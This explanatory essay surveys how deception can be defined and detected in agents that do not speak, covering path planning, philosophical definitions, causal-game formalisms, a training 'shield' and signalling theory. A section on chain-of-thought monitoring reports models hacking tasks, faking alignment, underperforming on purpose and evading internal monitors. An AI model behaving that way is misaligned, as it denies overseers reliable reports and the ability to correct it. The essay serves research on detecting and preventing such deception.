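# Defining and measuring deception in agents without a language channel

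## What does deception mean when the agent never speaks?

Deception is causing someone else to believe something false, usually on purpose. It often involves words, but animals, robots and game-playing programs can also mislead others by where they move and by what they show or hide. Such agents lack a language channel, meaning they produce no output, such as self-reports or written reasoning, that states their beliefs or plans in words. Investigators can therefore look for deception only in the agents' actions and, for machines, in their internal states.

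*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes a simple simulation in which an agent starts in the bottom right of a grid. Its true goal is in the upper right, so the honest route is roughly straight up. A false goal, which the agent does not need to reach, moves down the left side. In one version, the agent heads towards the false goal, adjusts its course as that goal moves, and turns to the true one only later. An observer who assumes that agents head towards their goals will at first expect the wrong destination. In another version, the agent stays on the line midway between the two goals, which shifts as the false goal moves, and commits late.

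Planning researchers use the term *exaggeration* for heading towards a decoy and *ambiguity* for staying noncommittal, as in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025). Masters and Sardina draw much the same contrast in *Deceptive Path-Planning* between simulation ("showing the false") and dissimulation (hiding the truth). Exaggeration wastes every step taken towards the decoy. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2025), convincing an observer of an entirely false goal often reduces short-term reward but has a stronger and more persistent effect.

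The engineers who build such planners readily call them deceptive, but whether the agent on the grid deceives anyone in the ordinary sense depends on what that sense requires.

### The traditional definition

The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing another to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. One dictionary leaves out these conditions on the deceiver's mind and defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Many philosophers find this too broad, for reasons collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The dictionary definition would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as deceiving, along with a woman who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a friend who thinks of C. S. Lewis.

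This definition doesn't require statements. It covers anything that can have beliefs, which may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants. It also makes "deceive" a success verb, like "persuade", so a feint that nobody falls for is only an attempt to deceive. In signalling games, the agent that may deceive is called the signaller, and the agent whose belief or action it affects is called the target. The traditional definition sets conditions on both.

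Some of the amendments philosophers have made to the definition of deception matter for silent agents. Thomas Carson's version requires only that the deceiver *not believe* the falsehood to be true. If Michael has no view about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it is in fact dangerous, he has deceived her on Carson's version. The formal definition for causal games adopts this weaker condition, as summarised in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023). Another amendment counts keeping a false belief alive as well as planting one. A third requires the deceiver to work through evidence, so giving a man a false belief by operating on his brain is not deception. Under this requirement, leaving misleading tracks would count as deceiving another robot, but overwriting its memory would not.

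### Lying, hiding, unpredictability and error

Lying is narrower than deceiving. On the traditional account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to someone else with the intention that they believe it, and making a statement requires conventional signs with an established meaning. In Kant's example of deceiving without a statement, a man packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. The bag is evidence of a journey, but packing it doesn't assert that he is going on one. A wedding ring on an unmarried person's hand can deceive in a similar way, although the ring is a conventional sign. Statements don't require speech, since people can also make them with semaphore, smoke signals or an agreed nod. Two robots with an established code of flashing lights could therefore presumably use it to lie to each other, if robots can lie at all, but a robot that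 only walks, blocks, grabs or waits cannot lie.

Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. If a man hides part of the newspaper so that his wife will not learn of a distant earthquake, she misses a true belief but acquires no false one. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call this negative deception. Others reply that he merely leaves her ignorant, since not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing it is Riga. Engineers tend to side with Chisholm and Feehan. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, define deception as fostering or maintaining false belief and then study agents that hide their goals. *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015) counts both communicating false information and hiding information as deception. The traditional definition counts only one of the two paths on the grid as deceptive,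 the feint, because it leads the observer to believe falsely that the agent will end up on the left. An observer who watches the noncommittal path and gives each goal even odds is only ignorant, and those odds may fairly summarize what anyone could know.

Unpredictability differs from both deception and being noncommittal. An agent that moves at random leaves everyone unsure of its next step, but its movements don't support any particular false conclusion, and an observer who knows that it moves at random has an accurate belief about it. The noncommittal agent moves fairly regularly, and only its destination is unclear.

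The remaining case is error, by either the robot or the observer. A robot with an outdated map may lead its followers to the wrong room; it has misled them, but it shares their false belief. Or the robot may go around an obstacle that the observer cannot see, and the observer may mistake the detour for a change of destination. Philosophers who reserve "deceive" for intentional cases use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intention. "Mislead" is therefore the safer word for behaviour whose cause is not yet known.

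### Agents, policies and world models

The conditions on the signaller concern its mental states, and the signaller is often a program, so it helps to know what such a program contains.

For Sahbane and colleagues, an *agent* is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. It need not have an inner life. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acquires a policy by acting, receiving positive or negative rewards, and adjusting. A delivery robot might gain points for reaching the loading bay and lose a few for every metre travelled. Its actions are haphazard at first, but its policy gradually shifts towards behaviour that earned more total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. The designer writes the reward function, which is the official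 definition of the agent's purpose.

Observers can infer an agent's goal from its route. An efficient agent avoids wasteful routes to its goal, so a route that would be wasteful for the bay and efficient for the exit suggests the exit. The feint exploits this inference. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) gives the example of a military commander who must move troops without revealing the destination, because an adversary who works it out can set an ambush. The commander wants to arrive efficiently, but moving efficiently reveals the destination.

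Reinforcement learners differ in how they reach their choices. A *model-free* agent learns which actions tend to pay in which situations and makes no forecast of what the world will do next. A *model-based* agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose, trying out a course of action internally before taking it. The learned predictor is its *world model*. (Work on path planning also uses "model-based" for methods that receive the rules of the environment in advance and have no need to learn them.)

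If the environment contains another agent, a good world model has to predict that agent too. The model might encode only that the guard goes left whenever the robot goes left, or it might represent something closer to a belief, such as where the guard thinks the robot is heading, and predict the guard's movement from that. Either would support the same feint in familiar conditions. An agent can also move misleadingly without a learned world model. Lewis and Miller trained model-free agents to disguise their destination, and the agents reached their true goal with a path cost about 1.1 times that of the best path. However, the researchers had given the agents a formula for what an observer would conclude and had made the observer's uncertainty part of how the agents chose their actions, so the agents did not have to discover that other minds could be misled.

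### What a language channel offers, and where it fails

An investigator can question a system that uses language. Many recent language models also produce a *chain of thought*, written reasoning that comes before the answer or action. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), models that exploit a flaw in their task often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". A model that only pretends to share its developers' goals may also reveal this in its reasoning before it has done anything wrong. The paper gives two reasons to expect models to reveal such things in writing. On hard problems, the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, has to use the written text as working memory because it has nowhere else to hold long sequences of reasoning steps. On easier problems, models tend to write out their reasoning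 even though they don't have to.

The second ground is weaker, and even the first guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning is written down, which may leave out the incriminating part. Questioning the system may also fail in just the case of interest, because a system that is keeping up a lie will keep it up under questioning, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model may also write its reasoning with a reader in mind. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in a "private thoughts" field during a game, but left the field out of their measurements because it was a prompted output that the models knew the system recorded.

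The chain of thought may be becoming less reliable as evidence of deception. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. According to OpenAI, these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, but still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

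Design changes could remove the text altogether. Korbak and colleagues warn that models which reason in internal numerical states might not need to put anything into words. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use in Astra of looped Transformers, which pass their internal states through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps.

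Smith and colleagues identify a problem with labelling a model's behaviour deceptive only when the model admits to deceiving in its chain of thought. Any deception the model does not verbalise is then labelled "honest". A detector that matches these labels may have learned only to find talk about deception, and testing it against the same labels cannot reveal this. Methods that work without a language channel would therefore be useful even for systems that talk.

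In people, the best evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what they claim. Smith and colleagues observe that a purely conversational model's actions cannot be firmly separated from its statements, so when it contradicts itself, an investigator cannot easily tell which statement reflects its belief. An agent on a grid makes no claims, but it is easier to study in one respect because its actions have consequences for it. Walking towards the decoy uses up time and reward, so the investigator needs to explain why the agent did it.

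### What an investigator has to establish without words

To apply the traditional definition to a silent agent, an investigator must establish what the agent led its target to believe, what it represented internally, and why it acted.

The target of the deception often can't speak either, so its beliefs have to be inferred from its behaviour. Suppose a guard watches the grid and runs to the left. The guard may believe that the agent is going left, may be covering the more dangerous exit without any belief about where the agent is going, or may chase anything that moves. In simulations, researchers often avoid this problem by calculating the target's belief. Lewis and Miller's formula gives a goal a higher probability the more efficient the path so far would be as a route to it. This is the belief of an idealised observer, and real observers may reason differently, although Lewis and Miller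 report that the ambiguity method of Liu and colleagues also worked against human observers.

A behaviour can be well suited to producing false beliefs even if the signaller does not represent those beliefs. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. The stick insect is at the bottom because its body fools predators and it has no control over this. An opossum that plays dead ranks higher because it responds to circumstances, though by instinct. Higher still is a poker player who bluffs to influence an opponent's beliefs and would play differently if those beliefs were different. Cases between the opossum and the poker player are harder to classify. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may have a *second-order belief*, a belief about what its owner believes, or it may equally have learned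 that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on regardless, it has probably learned a routine.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as representing something. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behaviour. Others require an internal structure that corresponds to the belief. The choice affects the method, because an investigator can test predictions of behaviour from outside the system but has to examine its internals to find such a structure.

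The agent's reason for acting is the hardest of the three to establish. An agent might swing left to avoid an obstacle, to get near something valuable by the decoy, out of a habit left over from training, or to send the guard the wrong way. According to Smith and colleagues, knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. We can guess fairly safely that animals want things like food and escape, so their actions can reveal their beliefs. With a reinforcement learner, knowing the reward its designer wrote does not establish what the agent wants. It need not be pursuing the reward as such, just as animals do not think about genetic fitness even though evolution selected them for it. When designers make misleading the observer part of the objective, as in the path-planning work, the behaviour is unsurprising, and one could argue that the intention to deceive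 belongs to the designers.

One test is to repeat the situation with a guard who cannot see. If the agent still swings left, the guard's belief was probably not the reason for the move. If the agent goes straight up instead, its choice depended on whether the guard could see, but it may still be tracking only where guards run when they can see it, not what they believe.

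## How do causal games define deception through belief and intention?

The test with a guard who cannot see compares what an agent did with what it would have done in a slightly different situation. Causal games make such comparisons exact because an analyst can change one part of the modelled situation and calculate how each agent would then act. The definitions of belief, intention and deception for these games refer only to behaviour, so they suit agents without a language channel. Sahbane and colleagues restate the definitions and apply them to two small games.

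In the first, the war game, a signaller knows whether it is strong or weak and chooses whether to defend its position or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and then decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller wants above all to avoid attack, but it also prefers, less strongly, to defend if it is strong and retreat if it is weak.

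### Drawing a situation as a causal game

A structural causal game represents a situation like this as a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses three kinds of node. Circles are chance variables, which no agent controls, squares are decisions, and diamonds are utilities, the numbers the agents try to maximise. In the war game, the signaller's strength is a chance variable, and each agent has one decision and one utility.

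An arrow into a decision is an information link, and it shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The war game has an arrow from the signaller's strength to the signaller's decision, and another from the signaller's decision to the target's. There is no arrow from the signaller's strength to the target's decision, because the target doesn't know the signaller's strength.

The modeller gives each chance variable and utility a rule that determines its value, or the probabilities of its values, from the variables with arrows into it. For a decision, as in *Discovering Agents* (2022), the modeller specifies only the information available, and the agent completes the model by choosing a policy. The policies form a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could raise its expected utility by changing its policy while the others kept theirs.

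The game is "structural" because the modeller puts all randomness into background variables, and fixed functions determine everything else. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to the background variables. Given a setting and a policy for each agent, every variable in the game has exactly one value, so the analyst can ask what would have happened in the same setting if an agent had acted differently. The war game has two settings that matter, one with a strong signaller and one with a weak one.

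An analyst intervenes on a variable by cutting the arrows into it and setting its value. In a game, the effect can depend on whether the agents learn of the intervention before they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a firm that sees whether a job applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working or lazy. If someone secretly forces the applicant to attend, the firm keeps its old hiring rule. If a lottery decides who attends and the firm knows this, it can't infer temperament from attendance, and if applicants are equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, its best policy is to hire everyone. Definitions of belief and intention need interventions that the agent knows about in advance, because they concern how it would choose if it knew that things were different.

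### Solving the war game

The signaller is strong with probability 0.9. It gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its strength. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target attacks if and only if the signaller retreats. The table compares two policies for the signaller.

| Signaller's policy | Its utility when strong | Its utility when weak | Its average | Target's average |
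|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The policies differ only when the signaller is weak. By defending, a weak signaller gives up the payoff of 1 for retreating but gains 2 for escaping attack. Defending when weak therefore gives the signaller an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, against 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 for honesty. The target does worse because it no longer attacks weak signallers.

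Always defending is the signaller's best reply to this target, since a strong signaller that retreated would get nothing. The target cannot do better either. It sees a defence every time, so the defence carries no information, and sparing the signaller is right nine times in ten. Its plan to attack any signaller that retreats does not lower its payoff, because none do. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, of the kind game theorists call *pooling* because both types of signaller act alike. The equilibrium depends on weak signallers being in the minority, because if most were weak, the target would do better to attack those that defend.

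These payoffs also allow a second equilibrium, which Sahbane and colleagues do not discuss, in which both types of signaller retreat and the target attacks only those that defend. This equilibrium is less plausible. A weak signaller already gets a payoff of 3 in it and could only do worse by defending, so a target that saw a signaller defend should infer that the signaller is strong and choose not to attack. Strong signallers would then start to defend.

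### Belief as a pattern of response

On the behavioural definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. Suppose a weak signaller defends and the target holds off. The target would also have held off if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

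Like the predictive account of belief that Smith and colleagues favour, this definition doesn't require anything inside the target that corresponds to the belief. It also doesn't allow for degrees of confidence. After seeing a defence, the target should still give the signaller a 0.9 chance of being strong. That estimate is correct, but the definition treats the target as simply believing that the signaller is strong, which is false one time in ten. The defence did not produce that belief, since the target would have held off without any signal. The weak signaller avoided the retreat that would have revealed its weakness, which is closer to sustaining a false belief than to creating one.

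A more serious problem is that caution can count as belief under the definition. Suppose a guard thinks that a robot is probably going right but covers the left exit because an escape there would be disastrous. The guard acts as it would if it saw the robot go left, and it would act differently if it saw the robot go right. By the behavioural definition, the guard therefore believes that the robot is going left. This problem does not arise in the war game, because the target's two possible mistakes are equally bad and so its choice depends on which type is more likely.

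### Intention as a reason for choosing a policy

The definition of intention also relies on a hypothetical change. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side-effect, even though he foresaw it.

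The full definition is longer because it handles two complications. First, an agent may have several reasons for acting, none sufficient alone. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, but would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Second, an agent may intend an outcome in some settings but not in others. For example, a spy signals to enemy submarines to send them into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine picks the minefield at random, the spy wanted this result but did not intentionally cause it.

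Ward and colleagues therefore define intention for a whole policy. To find out whether an agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Take an alternative from a *reference set* of policies that the agent could have followed instead.
2. Choose a set of variables that includes the outcome in question, and for each variable choose the settings in which to guarantee its value. The guaranteed value is the one that the variable has under the agent's actual policy. The given setting must be among those chosen for the outcome in question.
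3. Check that the alternative, with these guarantees in place, has at least as high an expected utility as the actual policy has without them.
4. Check that no smaller collection of variables or settings would have been enough.

The fourth step is the minimality condition. Without it, Bob would count as intending to destroy the car, because guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction would also remove his reason for starting the fire. The definition is *subjective*, meaning that the analyst calculates all of this in the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues restrict it to models with a single decision, but it fits the war game if the target follows a fixed policy, because the target's response is then just another variable.

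In the war game, the signaller's actual policy is to always defend, and the alternative is honesty. Without a guarantee, honesty earns 2.8 on average, less than the 2.9 from always defending. Guaranteeing that the target will not attack a strong signaller changes nothing, because an honest strong signaller defends and escapes attack anyway. If the guarantee covers a weak signaller instead, an honest weak signaller retreats safely and gets 3, which raises honesty's average to 3.0, above always defending. Guaranteeing non-attack in both settings also brings honesty to 3.0, but minimality rules this out because the weak setting is enough. The signaller therefore intends non-attack only when it is weak, even though it also escapes attack by defending when it is strong.

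### The choice of alternatives, and what the agent can influence

The verdict depends on including the honest policy in the reference set. If the only alternative were always to retreat, guaranteeing non-attack would raise that policy's average only to 2.1, below 2.9, and the target's restraint would not count as intended. A signaller that is usually strong has a reason to defend rather than retreat besides preventing an attack, since defending usually suits it.

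*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) introduces reference sets and shows that the choice of set can change what an agent counts as intending. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both the pay and the impression. Compared with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Including every possible alternative does not solve the problem. A philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics. If the alternatives include a programme with two schools and five clinics, he counts as intending to support only the schools, because with five schools guaranteed he would switch to the programme with more clinics.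 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the default action, such as doing nothing, or the action that society regards as moral. For deception, the honest policy is a natural choice, although someone still has to decide which policy is honest.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define what it means for an agent to intend to *affect* a variable, such as whether a patient survives. The agent then intends to *bring about* a particular value of that variable if it considers the value possible and no other possible value would be better for it. Ward and colleagues keep the idea behind the first step but object to the second because it can count a lucky outcome as intended. They describe a program that recommends videos and earns utility when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program even more, though its recommendations can't make this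 happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only while asleep, since that is the best outcome, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed some difficulty here themselves, remarking that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but does not intend to.

Ward and colleagues fix this by attaching intentions to settings and requiring the chosen settings to be minimal. If the user would fall asleep whatever the program did, guaranteeing the outcome in that setting cannot make any alternative more attractive, so the minimality requirement excludes that setting. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The fix also matters in the war game, because the older definition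 doesn't distinguish between settings. Under that definition, a signaller that always defends intends non-attack whether it is strong or weak.

The graph alone can rule out some intentions. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. The war game has such a path, from the signaller's decision through the target's decision to the signaller's utility. For any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some choice of functions and probabilities, but may not under others.

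### Deception

With belief and intention defined, the definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues give has three conditions. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if

1. the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target has a false belief about the proposition; and
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

In the war game, the proposition is that the signaller is strong. When a weak signaller defends, it intends the target not to attack, and the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The third condition, that the signaller does not believe it is strong, also holds. Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is weak, but this is a slip, because the condition concerns the same proposition that the target believes. When the signaller is strong, the target's belief is true, so there is no deception.

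The third condition holds because a signaller that always defends acts the same way whether it observes strength or weakness. Taken literally, the behavioural definition therefore gives it no belief about its own strength, which is slightly odd, since it has just observed whether it is strong or weak. This doesn't cause a problem here because the condition requires only the absence of a belief. But a definition that required the signaller to believe the proposition *false*, as the traditional one does, would count this signaller as not deceptive if it used behavioural belief.

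The first condition only requires the signaller to intend the target's decision. This also departs from the traditional definition, which requires the deceiver to intend the false belief itself. The difference hardly matters in the war game, because there the target's belief that the signaller is strong consists in not attacking when it would have attacked if it knew the signaller was weak.

Under the condition on intention, a signaller can mislead a target without deceiving it. In the less plausible equilibrium, where both types retreat, the target also falsely believes a weak signaller to be strong. But the weak signaller would have retreated under the honest policy as well. Guaranteeing non-attack in the weak setting would not improve the outcome of honesty, so the signaller does not intend non-attack there and does not deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise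 notes that the intent condition excludes accidental misleading, but it applies the condition to the design of an algorithm, where an outcome is intentional if producing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. That test would suit a path planner whose designers built it to mislead, but it would not settle whether a learner had come to mislead for reasons of its own. *AI Deception* leaves intention out of its definition.

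### The betting game

In the war game, the signaller's action affects its payoff both directly and through the target. The second game removes the direct effect. The game draws a number from 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability and separately gives the signaller a reason to mislead with probability 0.1. The signaller sees both results and then chooses 0, 1 or 2. The target sees only this choice and bets on which number was drawn. The signaller doesn't need words, since it could signal its choice by standing at one of three doors.

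The target wants to bet correctly, and the signaller usually benefits when it does. But when the signaller has a reason to mislead, it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. The honest policy always shows the true number, while the deceptive policy shows it nine times in ten and otherwise shows the next one.

Sahbane and colleagues don't give exact payoffs for the signaller. If it gets 1 for a correct bet and 2 for the wrong bet it sometimes prefers, honesty earns 1.0 on average and the deceptive policy earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The target still does best to follow the signal, which is right 90 per cent of the time, because a guess would be right only a third of the time. The deceptive policy and the trusting target are therefore in equilibrium, and would be as long as the signaller had a reason to mislead less than half the time.

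Suppose that the true number is 0 and the signaller, with a reason to mislead, shows 1. The target bets on 1, as it would if it saw that the number was 1, and it would bet differently if it saw that the number was not 1, so it falsely believes that the number is 1. The signaller does not believe this, since it would have shown 2 if the number had been 1. The signaller also intends the target to bet on 1, because showing the true number would serve it just as well if the target were going to make that bet anyway. All three conditions therefore hold. In the other nine cases out of ten, the target's belief is true.

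### A target that ignores the signal, and a signaller with no view

Suppose the target in the war game ignores what the signaller does and never attacks, because most signallers are strong. It still believes that a weak signaller is strong, since it would attack if it observed weakness. A weak signaller that defends may know this belief is false. But the target's decision is the same whatever the signaller does, so the signaller cannot intentionally cause it, and there is no deception. This seems right, because the target's false belief comes from its own policy of ignoring the signaller.

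Under the subjective version of intention, the definition can count as deception what would ordinarily be called only an attempt to deceive. Suppose the signaller wrongly thinks that the target is watching. In the signaller's own model, a defence prevents an attack, and it intends to prevent one. The target has a false belief that the signaller does not share, so all three conditions hold even though the signal had no effect on the target. To exclude this case, the definition would also have to require that the signal affected the target. Sahbane and colleagues avoid this problem because they calculate intentions in the actual game, in effect assuming that the signaller understands it.

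If the arrow from the signaller's strength to its decision is removed, the signaller must act without knowing whether it is strong. It can no longer follow the honest policy, and the obvious alternative to always defending is always retreating. As before, even with non-attack guaranteed, retreating would yield only 2.1, against 2.9 for defending. The signaller therefore does not intend non-attack, so it does not deceive.

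Now suppose defending reduces the signaller's payoff by 0.9, so that always defending yields 2.0. Retreating yields 2.1 if non-attack is guaranteed in both settings, but 1.9 if it is guaranteed only when the signaller is strong. Retreating is therefore better than always defending only with the guarantee in both settings, so the signaller intends non-attack in both. When the signaller is weak, the target falsely believes that it is strong and the signaller has no view on whether it is, so the signaller deceives the target. This is much like Michael's position in the unsafe bridge example.

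But if the cost rises from 0.9 to 1.0, always defending earns 1.9, and guaranteeing non-attack in the strong setting alone is enough to make retreating as good. Minimality then excludes the weak setting from the intention, so the signaller no longer deceives under the definition. This small change in cost reverses the verdict even though the signaller still defends and the target still doesn't attack. It is hard to see why an ignorant signaller's intention should disappear in the weak setting, since it cannot tell the two settings apart and defends for the same reason in both.

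Smith and colleagues hold that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead. The third condition does not exclude such an agent, because it has no beliefs and so does not believe the proposition. Only the intention condition could exclude it.

### Checking for deception during training

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that takes a game, both agents' policies, a reference policy and a proposition. For each possible setting, the program reports deception if the signaller intends the target's decision, the proposition is false, and the target believes it but the signaller does not. Because the program checks every setting, it finds every case that meets the definition for the supplied proposition. It does not look for other propositions about which the signaller might be deceiving the target.

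The check was used as a *shield* during training. A shield is a monitor that replaces unsafe behaviour with safe behaviour, and here it acts on whole policies. The signaller starts with a policy known to be safe. When training produces a better one, the program checks it against the current policy and adopts it only if it is not deceptive. An adopted policy becomes the reference for later checks. In the war game, always defending would raise the signaller's average from 2.8 to 2.9, but that policy fails the check in the weak setting, so the signaller stays honest.

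The researchers compared shielding with *path-specific objectives*, an earlier method that removes the signaller's reason to influence the target. The signaller trains in an altered game that lacks the arrow from its decision to the target's decision. No path runs from the signaller's decision through the target's decision to the signaller's utility, so the signaller cannot intend to cause the target's decision and, by definition, cannot deceive. In the altered war game, the signaller can gain only by taking the action that suits its strength, and it learns the honest policy.

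Without shielding or path-specific objectives, the signaller learned the deceptive policy in both games. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both. Path-specific objectives did equally well in the war game but failed in the betting game, where the signaller can gain only by influencing the target. Once the method removes this influence from the causal graph, all of the signaller's policies are equally good, so it has nothing to learn. The method removes helpful as well as harmful influence, and Sahbane and colleagues note that it would also stop an agent from teaching or coordinating with a person. Their conclusion that shielding tends to achieve higher reward rests on the betting game alone, since the two methods tied in the war game.

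They present the work as a proof of concept and admit that the best policies in these games can be found without training. Both games last a single step, whereas the agent on the grid misleads its observer over many moves. The target's policy is fixed. The researchers justify this by making opportunities for deception so rare that trusting the signal remains the target's best policy. If those opportunities became common, a target that could learn might respond differently. Shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and the researchers do not know whether it would reliably find good safe policies in other environments. The exhaustive search is feasible because the war game has two settings and the betting game has six. An environment with twenty independent yes-or-no features would have more than a million settings. Sahbane and colleagues suggest that larger problems might require checking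 a random sample of settings, which could miss a rare deception.

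## Can deception be defined without attributing beliefs or intentions?

The causal-game definition reduces belief and intention to patterns of choice, but an analyst who uses it must still work out why the signaller acted. A functional definition does not require this, because it attributes no beliefs or intentions to the signaller. It identifies deception by its effect on the target and, usually, by who benefits. Biologists needed such a definition because fireflies and butterflies mislead their predators or prey, and few people would attribute intentions to an insect.

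### False alarms

Suppose an animal gives an alarm call and its neighbour flees, but there is no predator. Under a definition that Mitchell published in 1986, this is deception, because the neighbour responded as it should to a predator that wasn't there. But the caller may simply have mistaken a branch for a hawk. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, therefore add a benefit to the signaller. On their definition, a signaller deceives a target if

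1. the target perceives a signal from the signaller;
2. the target responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal had its usual meaning; and
3. what the signal usually means is false on this occasion.

Researchers find a signal's usual meaning by observation. Alarm calls mean that a predator is near because animals mostly give them when one is, and those that hear them flee. A signaller benefits if more of its genes survive into later generations.

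The feint on the grid fits this definition if reward replaces fitness. Robots that head left usually end up on the left, so a guard that runs left responds appropriately, and the robot gains because it was going elsewhere. The definition doesn't refer to the robot's mental states. Searcy and Nowicki study how natural selection shapes signals, and they consider mental states largely irrelevant to that question because a false alarm has the same effects on fitness whether or not the caller can form an intention.

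The benefit condition doesn't exclude every error. A caller that mistakes a branch for a hawk may still eat the food its neighbours leave behind, and that one call then meets all three conditions.

Searcy and Nowicki's definition also excludes silence. If an animal calls when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet about smaller finds, its calls are still reliable. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applies the definition to AI because it doesn't require ascribing intent, but also counts withholding information as deception. People expect cooperation from an aligned AI system, whereas animals that compete for mates or territory have no reason to expect it from each other.

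### Misinformation in signalling games

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the functional view a mathematical form in his 2010 book *Signals*, which Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote and criticise. In the games he studies, as in the war game, only the signaller sees the state of the world, and the target acts on its signal. Both payoffs depend only on the state and the target's action. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give his measure of the information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q*:

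I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

Here P(q) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(q | m) is its probability afterwards. The result is positive if the signal raises the state's probability, negative if it lowers it, and zero if it leaves it unchanged. These are probabilities from the target's standpoint, but they need not be anyone's degrees of belief, since Skyrms wants the theory to cover even bacteria. An analyst can calculate them from how often signallers send each signal in each state.

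Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He says signallers deceive if they systematically send misinformation that benefits them and harms the target. He measures the benefit and harm by comparing each side's payoff with what it would have received if the target had known the true state.

Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with one of Skyrms's games, which they imagine as a mating problem. Females of a simple species are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability. A female knows her type and gives a call, then the male chooses where to mate. The table gives her payoff first and his second.

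| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one call and aquatic females have another. A male that hears the shared call assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the two types that make it. He chooses the beach, where he is certain to get a payoff of 8, because land and water would each give him an average payoff of 5.

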